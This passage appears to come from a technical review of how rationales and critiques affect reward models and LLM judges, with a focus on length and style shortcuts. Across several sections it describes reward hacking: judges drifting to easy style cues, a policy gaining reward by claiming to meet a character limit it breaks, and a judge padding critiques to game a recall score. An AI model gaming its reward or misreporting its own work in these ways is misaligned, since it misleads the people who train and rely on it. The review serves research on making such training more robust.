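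The researchers tested several versions on 170 pairs from their own dataset. The stricter measure counts an example as correct only if the model correctly ranks every pair of that example's responses.

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Examples with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 75% | 50% |
| Critique training on the annotators' own notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critique training on the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
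| Expanded notes, with a human critique supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The last row shows how much the reward head depends on its critique. Replacing the model's critique with a human one raised the stricter measure by 20 points, more than the gain from critique training. But the human critiques describe the judgement the model has to predict, so high accuracy in this row is not surprising.

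The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on pairs rose from 70% to 100% for questions that call for long answers and from 70% to 92% for video, but fell from 79% to 71% for questions with short answers. With only about ten examples in each category, some of these changes may be due to chance. Because the test pairs come from the training dataset, they probably share its regularities, including any related to length. The comparisons-only version lacks critiques as both targets and inputs, so we can't tell from the table which use helped.

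Training the reward head with accurate critiques may make it rely less on length, even if its ranking accuracy doesn't show this. In the least-squares illustration, a head trained with a noiseless measure of quality puts no weight on length. If it later uses self-written critiques with a noise variance of 1, it ranks 75% of pairs correctly. A head fitted to noisy critiques would rank 77% correctly, only two points more, but would put a weight of 0.29 on length. This works only if the mistakes in the self-written critiques are unrelated to length. If the model writes more positive critiques of long answers, its scores will favour them even though the reward head puts no weight on length.

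### Training the reasoning to help the scorer

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) object to training on a fixed set of critiques because the model's own critiques drift away from that set as the model changes. They also object because learning to imitate a good critique doesn't guarantee that the critique will help the reward head. Their method, LatentRM, uses no reference critiques and instead trains the reasoning according to how much it helps the reward head.

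LatentRM uses two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The generator reads the prompt and all candidate responses and writes a reasoning trace $z$, and the scorer reads everything and gives each response a number. If $y$ is the correct ranking, the objective for both is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the generator's weights, $\varphi$ are the scorer's, and $x$ includes the responses. Each training step has three parts:

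1. The generator writes eight traces for the same prompt.
2. The scorer learns from the correct ranking in the usual supervised way, with each trace as part of its input.
3. The generator receives $\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)$ as a reward for each trace, minus the average over the eight, and training makes the better traces more probable.

Suppose there are only two traces, and the scorer gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The rewards are then −0.22 and −0.69. After subtracting their average, the generator gets about +0.24 for the first trace and −0.24 for the second.

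This ties the reasoning to the score much more closely than a next-token loss does. But the preference labels become the only source of information about what counts as a good reason. If the longer response usually wins, a trace that identifies the longer response can make the correct ranking more probable and so get a higher reward. Human rationales at least add information from outside the labels, which LatentRM lacks.

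Lee and colleagues also filtered their training data to guard against shortcuts. They trained small networks to predict the preferences from simple text features, then discarded the 40% of examples these networks predicted best. They trained every model in their comparison on the remaining data, so the filter doesn't explain the differences between models. The following results are from RM-Bench, where the correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the wrong response has it in hard ones.

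| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no reasoning | 86.7% | 61.6% | 25.1 |
| Generative | 86.2% | 75.9% | 10.3 |
| Generator and scorer with separate objectives | 82.0% | 80.1% | 1.9 |
| LatentRM | 83.5% | 81.3% | 2.2 |

The difference in accuracy between easy and hard pairs is better evidence of reliance on style than overall accuracy. LatentRM did much better than the scalar model when style pointed to the wrong answer and slightly worse when it pointed to the right one, as expected of a model that relies less on style. But the totals combine length with Markdown formatting, so the effect of length alone is unknown.

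The third row suggests that the shared objective doesn't cause most of this. When Lee and colleagues rewarded the generator for writing correct rankings instead, the difference was just as small. Reading a reasoning trace before scoring seems to matter more than how the generator learns to write it. The scalar model also scored each response alone, whereas the others could compare the candidates. All results come from one training run per method.

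LatentRM's scorer often ranked responses correctly when the scores in the written trace were wrong. Lee and colleagues think this suggests that the scorer uses the reasoning and doesn't just copy the written scores. It could also be using the responses directly, and then the trace wouldn't fully explain why a response scored well.

### A language loss without reasons

A rationale loss may also help simply because it is a language loss. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language head but used no critiques. In the simplest version, the head learns to predict the chosen responses themselves, and the total loss is

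$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The reward head starts with random weights, and training it can distort useful features the network learned in pretraining. According to Yang and colleagues, the text loss limits this distortion and makes the model less likely to fit spurious features.

In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 pairs, the added loss barely changed accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection, from 72.1% to 73.2%. It raised accuracy more on HHH-Alignment, a separate dataset about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 73.4% to 79.8%. With only 40,000 training pairs, the gain on HHH-Alignment was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. The loss also improved best-of-N selection. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the score from a separate gold reward model rose by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 under ordinary training.

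If a rationale loss had removed a shortcut, we would also expect a small gain on familiar data and a larger one on unfamiliar data. To show that the reasons matter, an experiment needs a control with a similar amount of text but no useful reasons. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons-only version can't serve as that control because it has no language loss.

The extra loss may not need to involve text. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a reward model that uses one network both to make comparisons and to predict ratings of several attributes. The paper reports that predicting the ratings makes the reward harder to exploit on unfamiliar data.

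### Using the reason to constrain the reward

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness in the joint objective. Its method, ReCouPLe, restricts which parts of the reward may explain a preference. ReCouPLe scores the behaviour of simulated robot arms rather than chat responses, but the idea doesn't depend on robots.

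A network turns a robot's trajectory $\tau$ (its sequence of observations and actions) into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector $g$ and the reason for a preference into a vector $e$. The reward is $r(\tau) = \phi(\tau)^\top g$, which ReCouPLe splits into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$r_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\big(\phi(\tau)^\top e\big)\big(e^\top g\big)}{\|e\|^2}, \qquad r_\perp(\tau) = r(\tau) - r_\parallel(\tau).$$

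If $\Delta$ denotes the chosen trajectory's value minus the rejected one's, the strict version of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r_\parallel) + \lambda_1\,(\Delta r_\perp)^2 + \lambda_2 \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{|r_\parallel|}{|r_\parallel| + |r_\perp|} - \alpha\right).$$

The Bradley-Terry term uses only the part of the reward along the reason. The squared term penalises any difference in the remainder, and the last term keeps the reason from making up the whole reward. A looser version only requires the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference in the remainder, and adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.

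Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger one is always red in training. Let the first number in $\phi$ represent size and the second redness, with $e = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. Picking up the large red cube gives $\phi = (2, 1)$ and a reward of 3. Picking up the small blue one gives $(1, 0)$ and a reward of 1. Half of this 2-point gap comes from colour. If the cubes swap colours, the vectors become $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and both rewards are 2. The squared term penalises the part of the gap that comes from colour. If training removes that part, picking up the larger cube earns 1 point more than picking up the smaller one, whatever their colours.

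Hwang and colleagues tested this kind of swap. They also included a model with a plain auxiliary loss, the closest match to an ordinary rationale loss. This model learned to predict preferences from a separate reason score, $\phi(\tau)^\top e$, while its reward remained unrestricted. The table gives average accuracy after the colours changed.

| Robot's input and number of training tasks | No reasons | Auxiliary reason loss | ReCouPLe, strict version |
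|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical state, two tasks | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Numerical state, four tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Images, two tasks | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Images, four tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

The auxiliary loss did not help the models with numerical input but helped considerably with images. This fits the gradient argument, since better features can reduce the use of a shortcut but don't have to. Removing the squared term from ReCouPLe gave a similar result. With numerical input and two tasks, the removal lowered accuracy after the swap from 87% to 73%, close to the result without reasons.

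The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the reason direction represents size. If the larger cube were red in every training pair, the network could encode redness along $e$ and satisfy the loss perfectly. In these experiments, the larger cube is red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, but the stated reason in both is that the cube is larger. A chat dataset would need similar variation, with the same reason attached to some pairs where the longer answer won and some where the shorter one did.

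Not every pair needs a reason. When only a quarter of the pairs had one, accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 78%, compared with 82% when all of them did and 54% for a single-task model trained without reasons. Training on 16 different wordings of the reason raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. In another test, the background colour predicted the preference, and different pairs had different reasons. Reversing the colours cut an ordinary model's accuracy to 23% on one task and 11% on the other, but the looser version of ReCouPLe reached 79% and 90% on the same tasks.

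The method would be harder to apply to chat. In these experiments, a program generated the reasons from known features of the task, so they were relevant and accurate. People often prefer an answer for several reasons, and the strict version would penalise every legitimate difference that the stated reason leaves out. "More complete" might also point in nearly the same direction as "longer" in a language model's representation, so projecting onto one would keep much of the other.

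### Rationales in direct preference optimisation

The most explicit claim that rationales reduce a preference for long answers comes from work on DPO. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a rationale term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,\, y_c \succ y_r).$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the rationale term. The policy's own probabilities define the reward, so both terms train the same weights, and there is no separate reward head that the rationale term would leave untrained. But nothing in the loss penalises length. The model is also told which response won when it learns to write the rationale, so it only has to explain the preference, which is easier than predicting it.

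The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with rationales that the same model had written.

| Dataset | Average length of policy's answers, ordinary DPO | With rationales | Average length of chosen and rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 2,021 | 364 | 784 and 978 characters |
| UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 | 1,305 and 1,124 characters |

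GPT-4o preferred the rationale-trained policy's answers to those from ordinary DPO in more than 60% of comparisons on both datasets. These answers won despite being much shorter, which is encouraging because language-model judges often favour long answers. A model trained on shuffled rationales did far worse, so the content of the rationales also mattered.

The Orca result may be an overcorrection, in which the policy learned to prefer short answers instead of learning to ignore length. If the output lengths are also in characters, the rationale-trained policy's answers were less than half as long as the chosen responses in its training data. Just and colleagues observe that outputs become much shorter when rationales mention conciseness, and their more general rationales often mentioned it. Training the same model to write brief explanations might also have made its other answers brief.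 Output length alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Evidence on length and token frequency

Few papers on reward-model shortcuts discuss rationale losses. Liu and colleagues' list of earlier remedies includes ensembles of reward models, weight averaging, disentangled rewards, causal reward models and robust training objectives, but not rationale losses. Most studies that train on rationales or related text don't measure reliance on length.

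| Study | Claim about length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | Rationales reduce verbosity | Length of the policy's answers |
| Lee and colleagues | LatentRM resists long or heavily formatted answers | Accuracy on pairs that vary in style; length of the policy's answers |
| Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues | Length bias is one motivation for using critiques | Accuracy only |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Accuracy only |
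| Yang and colleagues | None specific to length, but less fitting of spurious features | Accuracy on other datasets; scores from a gold reward model |
| Hwang and colleagues | None, since the cue is colour | Accuracy after the cue changes |

Lee and colleagues' policy wrote the shortest answers of any they trained against a reward model, averaging 1,289 tokens. This is indirect evidence at best, because a policy's output length also depends on its starting point and how long it trains.

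*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a more direct test on another kind of reward model. The test took 300 preference pairs from RewardBench 2 and compared scores for rewrites of the chosen response that had the same content but different lengths. The paper reports that length did not affect the scores from its regularised models. The regularisation isn't a rationale loss, but the test needs only a model that outputs scores, so it would work equally well on the reward models in the table.

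None of these studies measures reliance on token frequency. There is some reason to expect a rationale loss to reduce it less than it reduces reliance on length. Predicting the next token of a critique requires the network to estimate each token's probability, and common tokens are more probable on average. The loss therefore helps preserve the information a reward head would need to favour common words. In their work on inherited preferences, Christian, Thompson and colleagues similarly suggested that training designed to preserve text generation may also preserve the base model's preferences.

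## Does supervising a judge's stated reasons make its verdicts sounder?

Supervising a judge's stated reasons probably makes its verdicts sounder, but the size of the benefit varies a lot between studies. A generative reward model (a "judge") writes its reasons before its verdict, so developers can check the reasons and reward the judge for good ones. In four studies from 2026, judges trained this way gave reasons that agreed better with reference reasons, and each study reports more accurate verdicts from its own method. But the latest study found almost no gain from two of the earlier methods, and none of the four tested whether the judges relied less on length.

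### Why correct verdicts are a weak training signal

Judges usually learn from verdicts alone. For each preference pair, the judge writes several judgements, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the correct verdict more probable. This works well in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. But a judge chooses between two responses, so a random guess is right half the time.

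*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduces the RM-NLHF method, compares how often models give right answers with faulty reasoning when judging responses and on mathematics problems. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check models' critiques against human ones. When the models chose the right response, their critiques were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, right answers with faulty reasoning were extremely rare.

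Suppose a judge writes eight judgements comparing answer B from the February example with D, which adds a false claim about 2100. In four it chooses B because D is wrong, and in the other four because B is shorter. If the reward depends only on the verdict, all eight earn 1. The usual training method compares each reward with the group's average, so it favours none of the eight over the others, and the judge doesn't learn from this pair whether to check facts or compare lengths.

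### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a February 2026 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed a measure called Rationale Consistency. The researchers started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into concrete points and dropped vague remarks. The researchers kept 1,000 response pairs with three to seven points each.

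To take the test, a judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as its top five, and gives a verdict. Another language model then scores how fully each reason makes each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a broad statement like "the second response is better written" can't match several at once. Rationale Consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers:

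$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $n_k$ is the number of human points for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows.

In one pair from the study, two judges reached the same verdict in different ways. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. The human annotators and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini all preferred the second response.

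| Human point | Found by o3 | Found by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The first response leaves out the name "Tips" | Yes | No |
| The first response uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | No | No |
| The first response exceeds 100 characters | Yes | No |
| The second response leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |

On this pair, o3 scores 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0. The o3-mini judge credited the second response for its emoji, its clear labels, and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it did not count the characters. A policy trained against a judge like this could earn rewards by claiming to meet a limit without meeting it.

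The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching a right verdict for a wrong reason. The term more often describes a model that hides its goals during training, and nothing here suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

Among 19 models, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its reasons were almost 50% less consistent with the annotators' reasons. The best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. A valid point that the annotators didn't mention earns no credit, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the models' reasons were bad. The measure is at least stable. Two language models gave almost identical scores when they matched the judges' reasons to the annotators' ($R^2 = 0.983$), and the ranking of judges stayed similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

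### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

The Qwen researchers then used the matches as a training signal. Their reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k.$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the number of human points. In the sum, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives five reasons. If its first and third reasons match, the score for reasons is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, the score is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4$, or about 0.16. The judge scores higher when it puts the important reasons first, but adding weak reasons at the end of the list doesn't lower the score.

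The comparison below uses the same training procedure with and without the score for reasons.

| Training | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Verdict-only training made the reasons worse, even though it earned nearly the same rewards for verdicts during training as the joint reward method did. The joint reward helped a lot on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data. In creative writing, a new domain, it raised consistency by only 1.4 percentage points over the untrained judge. Its main benefit there was preventing the decline that verdict-only training caused.

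The researchers also classified the flaws in the judges' reasons. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons based only on style, which here includes format, length and tone, also became much more common, as did claims too vague to check. The researchers' explanation is that careful checking takes effort and adds little to the verdict reward, so the judge gradually replaces it with easier cues that yield about as much reward.

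With the joint reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. This fall is less impressive than it looks because the instructions for splitting up the human explanations told GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors, so a judge could learn to get a higher reward by replacing praise with criticism. Reasons based only on style returned to about their level before training, while several other flaws nearly disappeared.

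Verdicts improved as well, particularly on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The researchers tested the larger judge in RLHF by training one policy against each version and evaluating both on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests. The joint reward raised the creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. The score on the other hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

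Rewarding only the reasons let the verdicts diverge from the reasoning, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. RM-NLHF reports a milder version. When good reasons earned credit even after a wrong verdict, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by about half a percentage point, and the similarity between the judge's critiques and human ones stopped improving late in training.

A judge can also learn to reason from explanations written by a model rather than by people. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to justify a given preference label, then had it write reasons for about a million labelled pairs. They trained their judge to imitate both the reasons and the labels. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, close to the scores of the Qwen team's larger judge. But it was trained on different data, and far more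 of it, so these scores don't show which kind of supervision works better.

### Spurious correctness and R-Align

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, replace the point-by-point score with a yes-or-no test. A second model, the meta-judge, picks out the decisive points in a reference explanation and decides whether the judge's reasons cover them. A correct verdict whose reasons fail this test is "spuriously correct". The rate of spurious correctness is

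$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with mismatched reasons}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}.$$

If a judge chooses correctly in 75 of 100 pairs and the meta-judge rejects its reasons in 30 of those 75, then 40% of its correct verdicts rest on rejected reasons. Its "fidelity score", the share of all pairs in which both the verdict and the reasons are right, is 45%.

Lai and colleagues developed the measure after comparing two judges, the Reward Reasoning Model RRM-32B and the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B.

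| Benchmark | Accuracy of RRM-32B | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness of RRM-32B | Spurious correctness of Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The researchers used each judge to train a policy from Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on separate tests kept improving, but with RRM-32B it collapsed. The judges' accuracy on the benchmarks failed to predict this collapse. The comparison doesn't prove that bad reasons caused it, because the two judges also differ in size and training.

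The R-Align training method gives a judgement a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and the meta-judge accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues compared it with verdict-only training on the same data and tested both on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| | Verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
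| | R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| | Verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| | R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% |

For the 14-billion-parameter judge, verdict-only training again made the reasons worse while accuracy rose slightly. The same thing happened on the other two benchmarks, where spurious correctness rose by about nine points. The 8-billion-parameter judge hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks, so verdict-only training doesn't always damage the reasons. R-Align lowered spurious correctness in every case.

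These results depend on a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and served as the benchmark's meta-judge. It also had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, against 11.7% for the runner-up, GPT-5 with reasoning. The benchmark may partly measure how closely a judge's explanations resemble Gemini's.

Lai and colleagues reply with a human check, in which annotators decided whether Qwen3-14B's reasons agreed with the reference for 53 of its correct verdicts. Gemini's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines precision, the share of a checker's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds.) This is fairly reassuring about the matching step. But about 60% of Qwen3-14B's reasons match, so if matches count as the positives, a checker that always answered "match" would score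 0.75. The check also doesn't cover the quality of the references or Gemini's grading of its own reasons.

The researchers also acknowledge that a judge might have a valid reason that the reference omits. They respond that strong models from several companies have low rates of spurious correctness, so good judges seem to settle on the same reasons. This is some evidence that the references are sensible, though language models could also share habits of explanation that people don't have.

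The results for trained policies don't depend on Gemini's grading. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training.

| Size of judge | Untrained judge | Verdict-only judge | R-Align judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

R-Align improved on verdict-only training by a little over two points. Most of the gain came from WildBench and Arena-Hard v2, where language models grade answers to open-ended requests. But the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge was worse at following precise instructions than the verdict-only policy (26.9 against 30.3 on IFBench).

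Lai and colleagues also report that a judge's fidelity score predicts the quality of the resulting policy far better than its accuracy does, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.37 on HelpSteer3. But the analysis covers only seven judges, and much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B, which was fairly accurate but produced the worst policy. For the six Qwen3-based judges in the table above, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy.

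The table also shows that verdict-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness by seven points, yet the policy trained with that judge was slightly better than the one trained with the untrained judge. Worse reasons therefore don't always lead to a worse policy, at least when the verdicts improve.

### Learning from a small number of human critiques

Few preference datasets include written reasons, and RM-NLHF (January 2026) was designed for this situation. About 36,000 of its 164,000 training pairs had human critiques.

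The researchers first tested ways of grading a judge's critique on 49 examples they had labelled by hand. When asked directly whether the critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels in 73% of cases and the cheaper GPT-5 mini in only 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini for training, so the grade is probably wrong about one time in seven.

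RM-NLHF gives a correct verdict 1 point, plus a bonus if its critique is similar enough to the human one. A wrong verdict gets nothing. Unlike R-Align, RM-NLHF therefore still rewards correct verdicts with bad reasons, though less than those with good reasons. For pairs without a human critique, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus. MetaRM keeps training alongside the judge because its predictions would otherwise become less accurate as the judge's writing changes.

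The bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. (The paper states the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) The researchers also tried giving the bonus only for pairs with human critiques and using verdicts alone for the rest. The judge then did worse than with no bonus, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards across the two kinds of pair.

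The improvement in the judge also led to a better policy. On Arena-Hard v2, a policy trained against the RM-NLHF judge won 52% of comparisons with a policy trained against a verdict-only judge and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model judges.

The way a method grades critiques also affects how a judge can exploit it. When the RM-NLHF researchers graded the judge only on recall, the share of human arguments it found, the judge learned to pile up critiques. Its reward rose but its benchmark accuracy fell. F1 discourages this by lowering the score when a critique contains many arguments that don't match the human ones. The Qwen team's reward has no such penalty for reasons at the end of the list, although the team doesn't report that its judge exploited this.

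Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single grade wastes much of what a human critique contains. In their method, one model learns from human critiques to write a short list of key points for each pair. A second model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

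A critique that matches two of four points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting the point it got wrong would raise its score to 4/6, or 0.67, so the judge loses more for a false claim than for an omission. As in RM-NLHF, the score is added as a bonus only when the verdict is correct.

The labels also help with difficult pairs. If all of the judge's attempts at a pair give the wrong verdict, they receive the same reward and the judge learns nothing. EnGRICH then prompts the judge to revise one attempt, showing it which points were missing or incorrect but not which response should win. A revision that reaches the right verdict replaces the failed attempt and receives a reward.

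Li and colleagues also compared the earlier methods directly. They trained two small judges on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale Consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

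Neither of the earlier methods clearly beat verdict-only training, while EnGRICH beat it by about three points. This result is much less favourable to Rationale Consistency than those in its own paper. However, that method can only use pairs with human critiques, so it trained on 12,000 pairs, while the verdict-only judge trained on all 60,000. It still matched or nearly matched that judge. A fairer comparison would have trained a verdict-only judge on the same 12,000 pairs. Li and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing well, as the researchers behind the earlier methods did in their own papers.

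Both the bonus for critiques and the guided revisions seem to contribute to EnGRICH's advantage. The Gemma judge's average over the seven benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 68.2% without the bonus and to 69.3% without the revisions. Limiting both to the pairs with human critiques gave 67.4%, no better than verdict-only training.

The largest fall, to 66.7%, came from freezing the model that writes the key points after its initial training on human critiques. Normally it keeps learning throughout, and for pairs without human critiques, it is rewarded more when its key points score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. So the supervision of reasons worked best when the key points continued to adapt to the preference labels. This could reintroduce a shortcut. If the longer response usually wins, a key point such as "the second response is more detailed" would help separate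 correct verdicts from wrong ones. The model is instructed to give specific evidence in its key points, which should discourage such points, but the study doesn't measure how often they appear.

EnGRICH also produced the best policies in Li and colleagues' tests. On AlpacaEval 2, its policy had a length-controlled score of 42.8%, compared with 40.5% for verdict-only training, 40.4% for RM-NLHF, 40.2% for Rationale Consistency and 39.6% for the starting model.

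### What the studies measure about length

The four studies examine the reasons that judges write, the accuracy of their verdicts and the policies trained against those judges. None of the studies measures reliance on length directly, because none changes only the length of a response to see whether the verdict changes.

The stated reasons show some encouraging signs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that the verdict-only judge used words like "comprehensive" and "detailed" more often, while the RM-NLHF judge used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often. The Qwen team's joint reward reversed the rise in style-only reasons. But a judge could stop mentioning length and still be influenced by it, since a stated reason needn't be what produced the verdict. Mentioning length can also be legitimate, as when one HelpSteer3 annotator criticised a response for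 being "overly verbose" because it contained irrelevant material.

RM-Bench can show whether a judge relies on style, because it contains a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed Markdown version of each correct and each incorrect response, which gives nine comparisons per question. But the Qwen team and Li and colleagues both report results by subject or overall, not by whether the wrong response was the more elaborate one. These averages can hide a clear reliance on style. A judge with 95% accuracy when the right response is more elaborate, 75% when the styles match and 55% when the wrong response is more elaborate would have the same average as a judge with 75% accuracy in all three cases.

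Results from policies are harder still to interpret. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers than the verdict-only policy, so verbosity doesn't explain its wins, but its judge might penalise length instead of ignoring it. Lai and colleagues' policies provide even less evidence, because every run had a length limit. A response received −1 if it exceeded the length of a reference answer by more than a set margin, which narrowed from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones. A judge's preference for length could therefore have little effect beyond that margin.

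Reference reasons can also hide a preference for length in the labels. For two of their three benchmarks and most of their training data, Lai and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and had it write a justification. On PPE-Preference, Gemini's own verdicts agreed with only 62.7% of the labels, yet it had to justify all of them. If a labeller had chosen an answer only because it was longer, Gemini might well have attributed the choice to the answer's content.

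All four methods also credit a judge's reasons only if its verdict matches the label. This works well when the labels reflect quality and the judge has been using length as a substitute for checking, but it can't correct labels that themselves favour length. If a labeller preferred the padded answer C to B, a judge that chose B and correctly identified the padding would get no reward from any of the four methods, while one that chose C and gave a reason resembling the reference would get the full reward.

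## When do rationales fail to remove a shortcut?

Training on rationales can leave a shortcut in place, and in some experiments it has made models rely on shortcuts more. The stated reason may not influence the verdict, may not be the labeller's actual reason, or may itself contain a shortcut. The most direct test is from 2022 and used small models on tasks other than reward modelling, but it had controls that most reward-model studies lack.

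### Self-rationalisation and spurious cues

*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) compares models trained to give only an answer with models trained to give an answer followed by a human-written reason. The comparison used six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters. One task was natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), with 1,000 to 100,000 training examples. The other was answering multiple-choice common-sense questions, with up to 7,598 examples.

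The inference data contain many shortcuts. For instance, examples with the word "sleeping" tend to be contradictions, and a second sentence that reuses most of the first one's words tends to follow from it. The researchers separated test examples in which these cues lead to the right answer ("easy") from those in which they lead to a wrong one ("hard"). They also used two outside test sets, including HANS, which targets superficial similarities in wording and grammar.

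Training with rationales made the BART and GPT-2 models less reliant on shortcuts in natural language inference when training data were scarce. With more data, most models trained with rationales did worse on the hard examples than models trained without them. The T5 models trained with rationales did worse on HANS at every data size. Results on the commonsense questions were mixed, and most gains on the hard questions were no larger than the standard errors.

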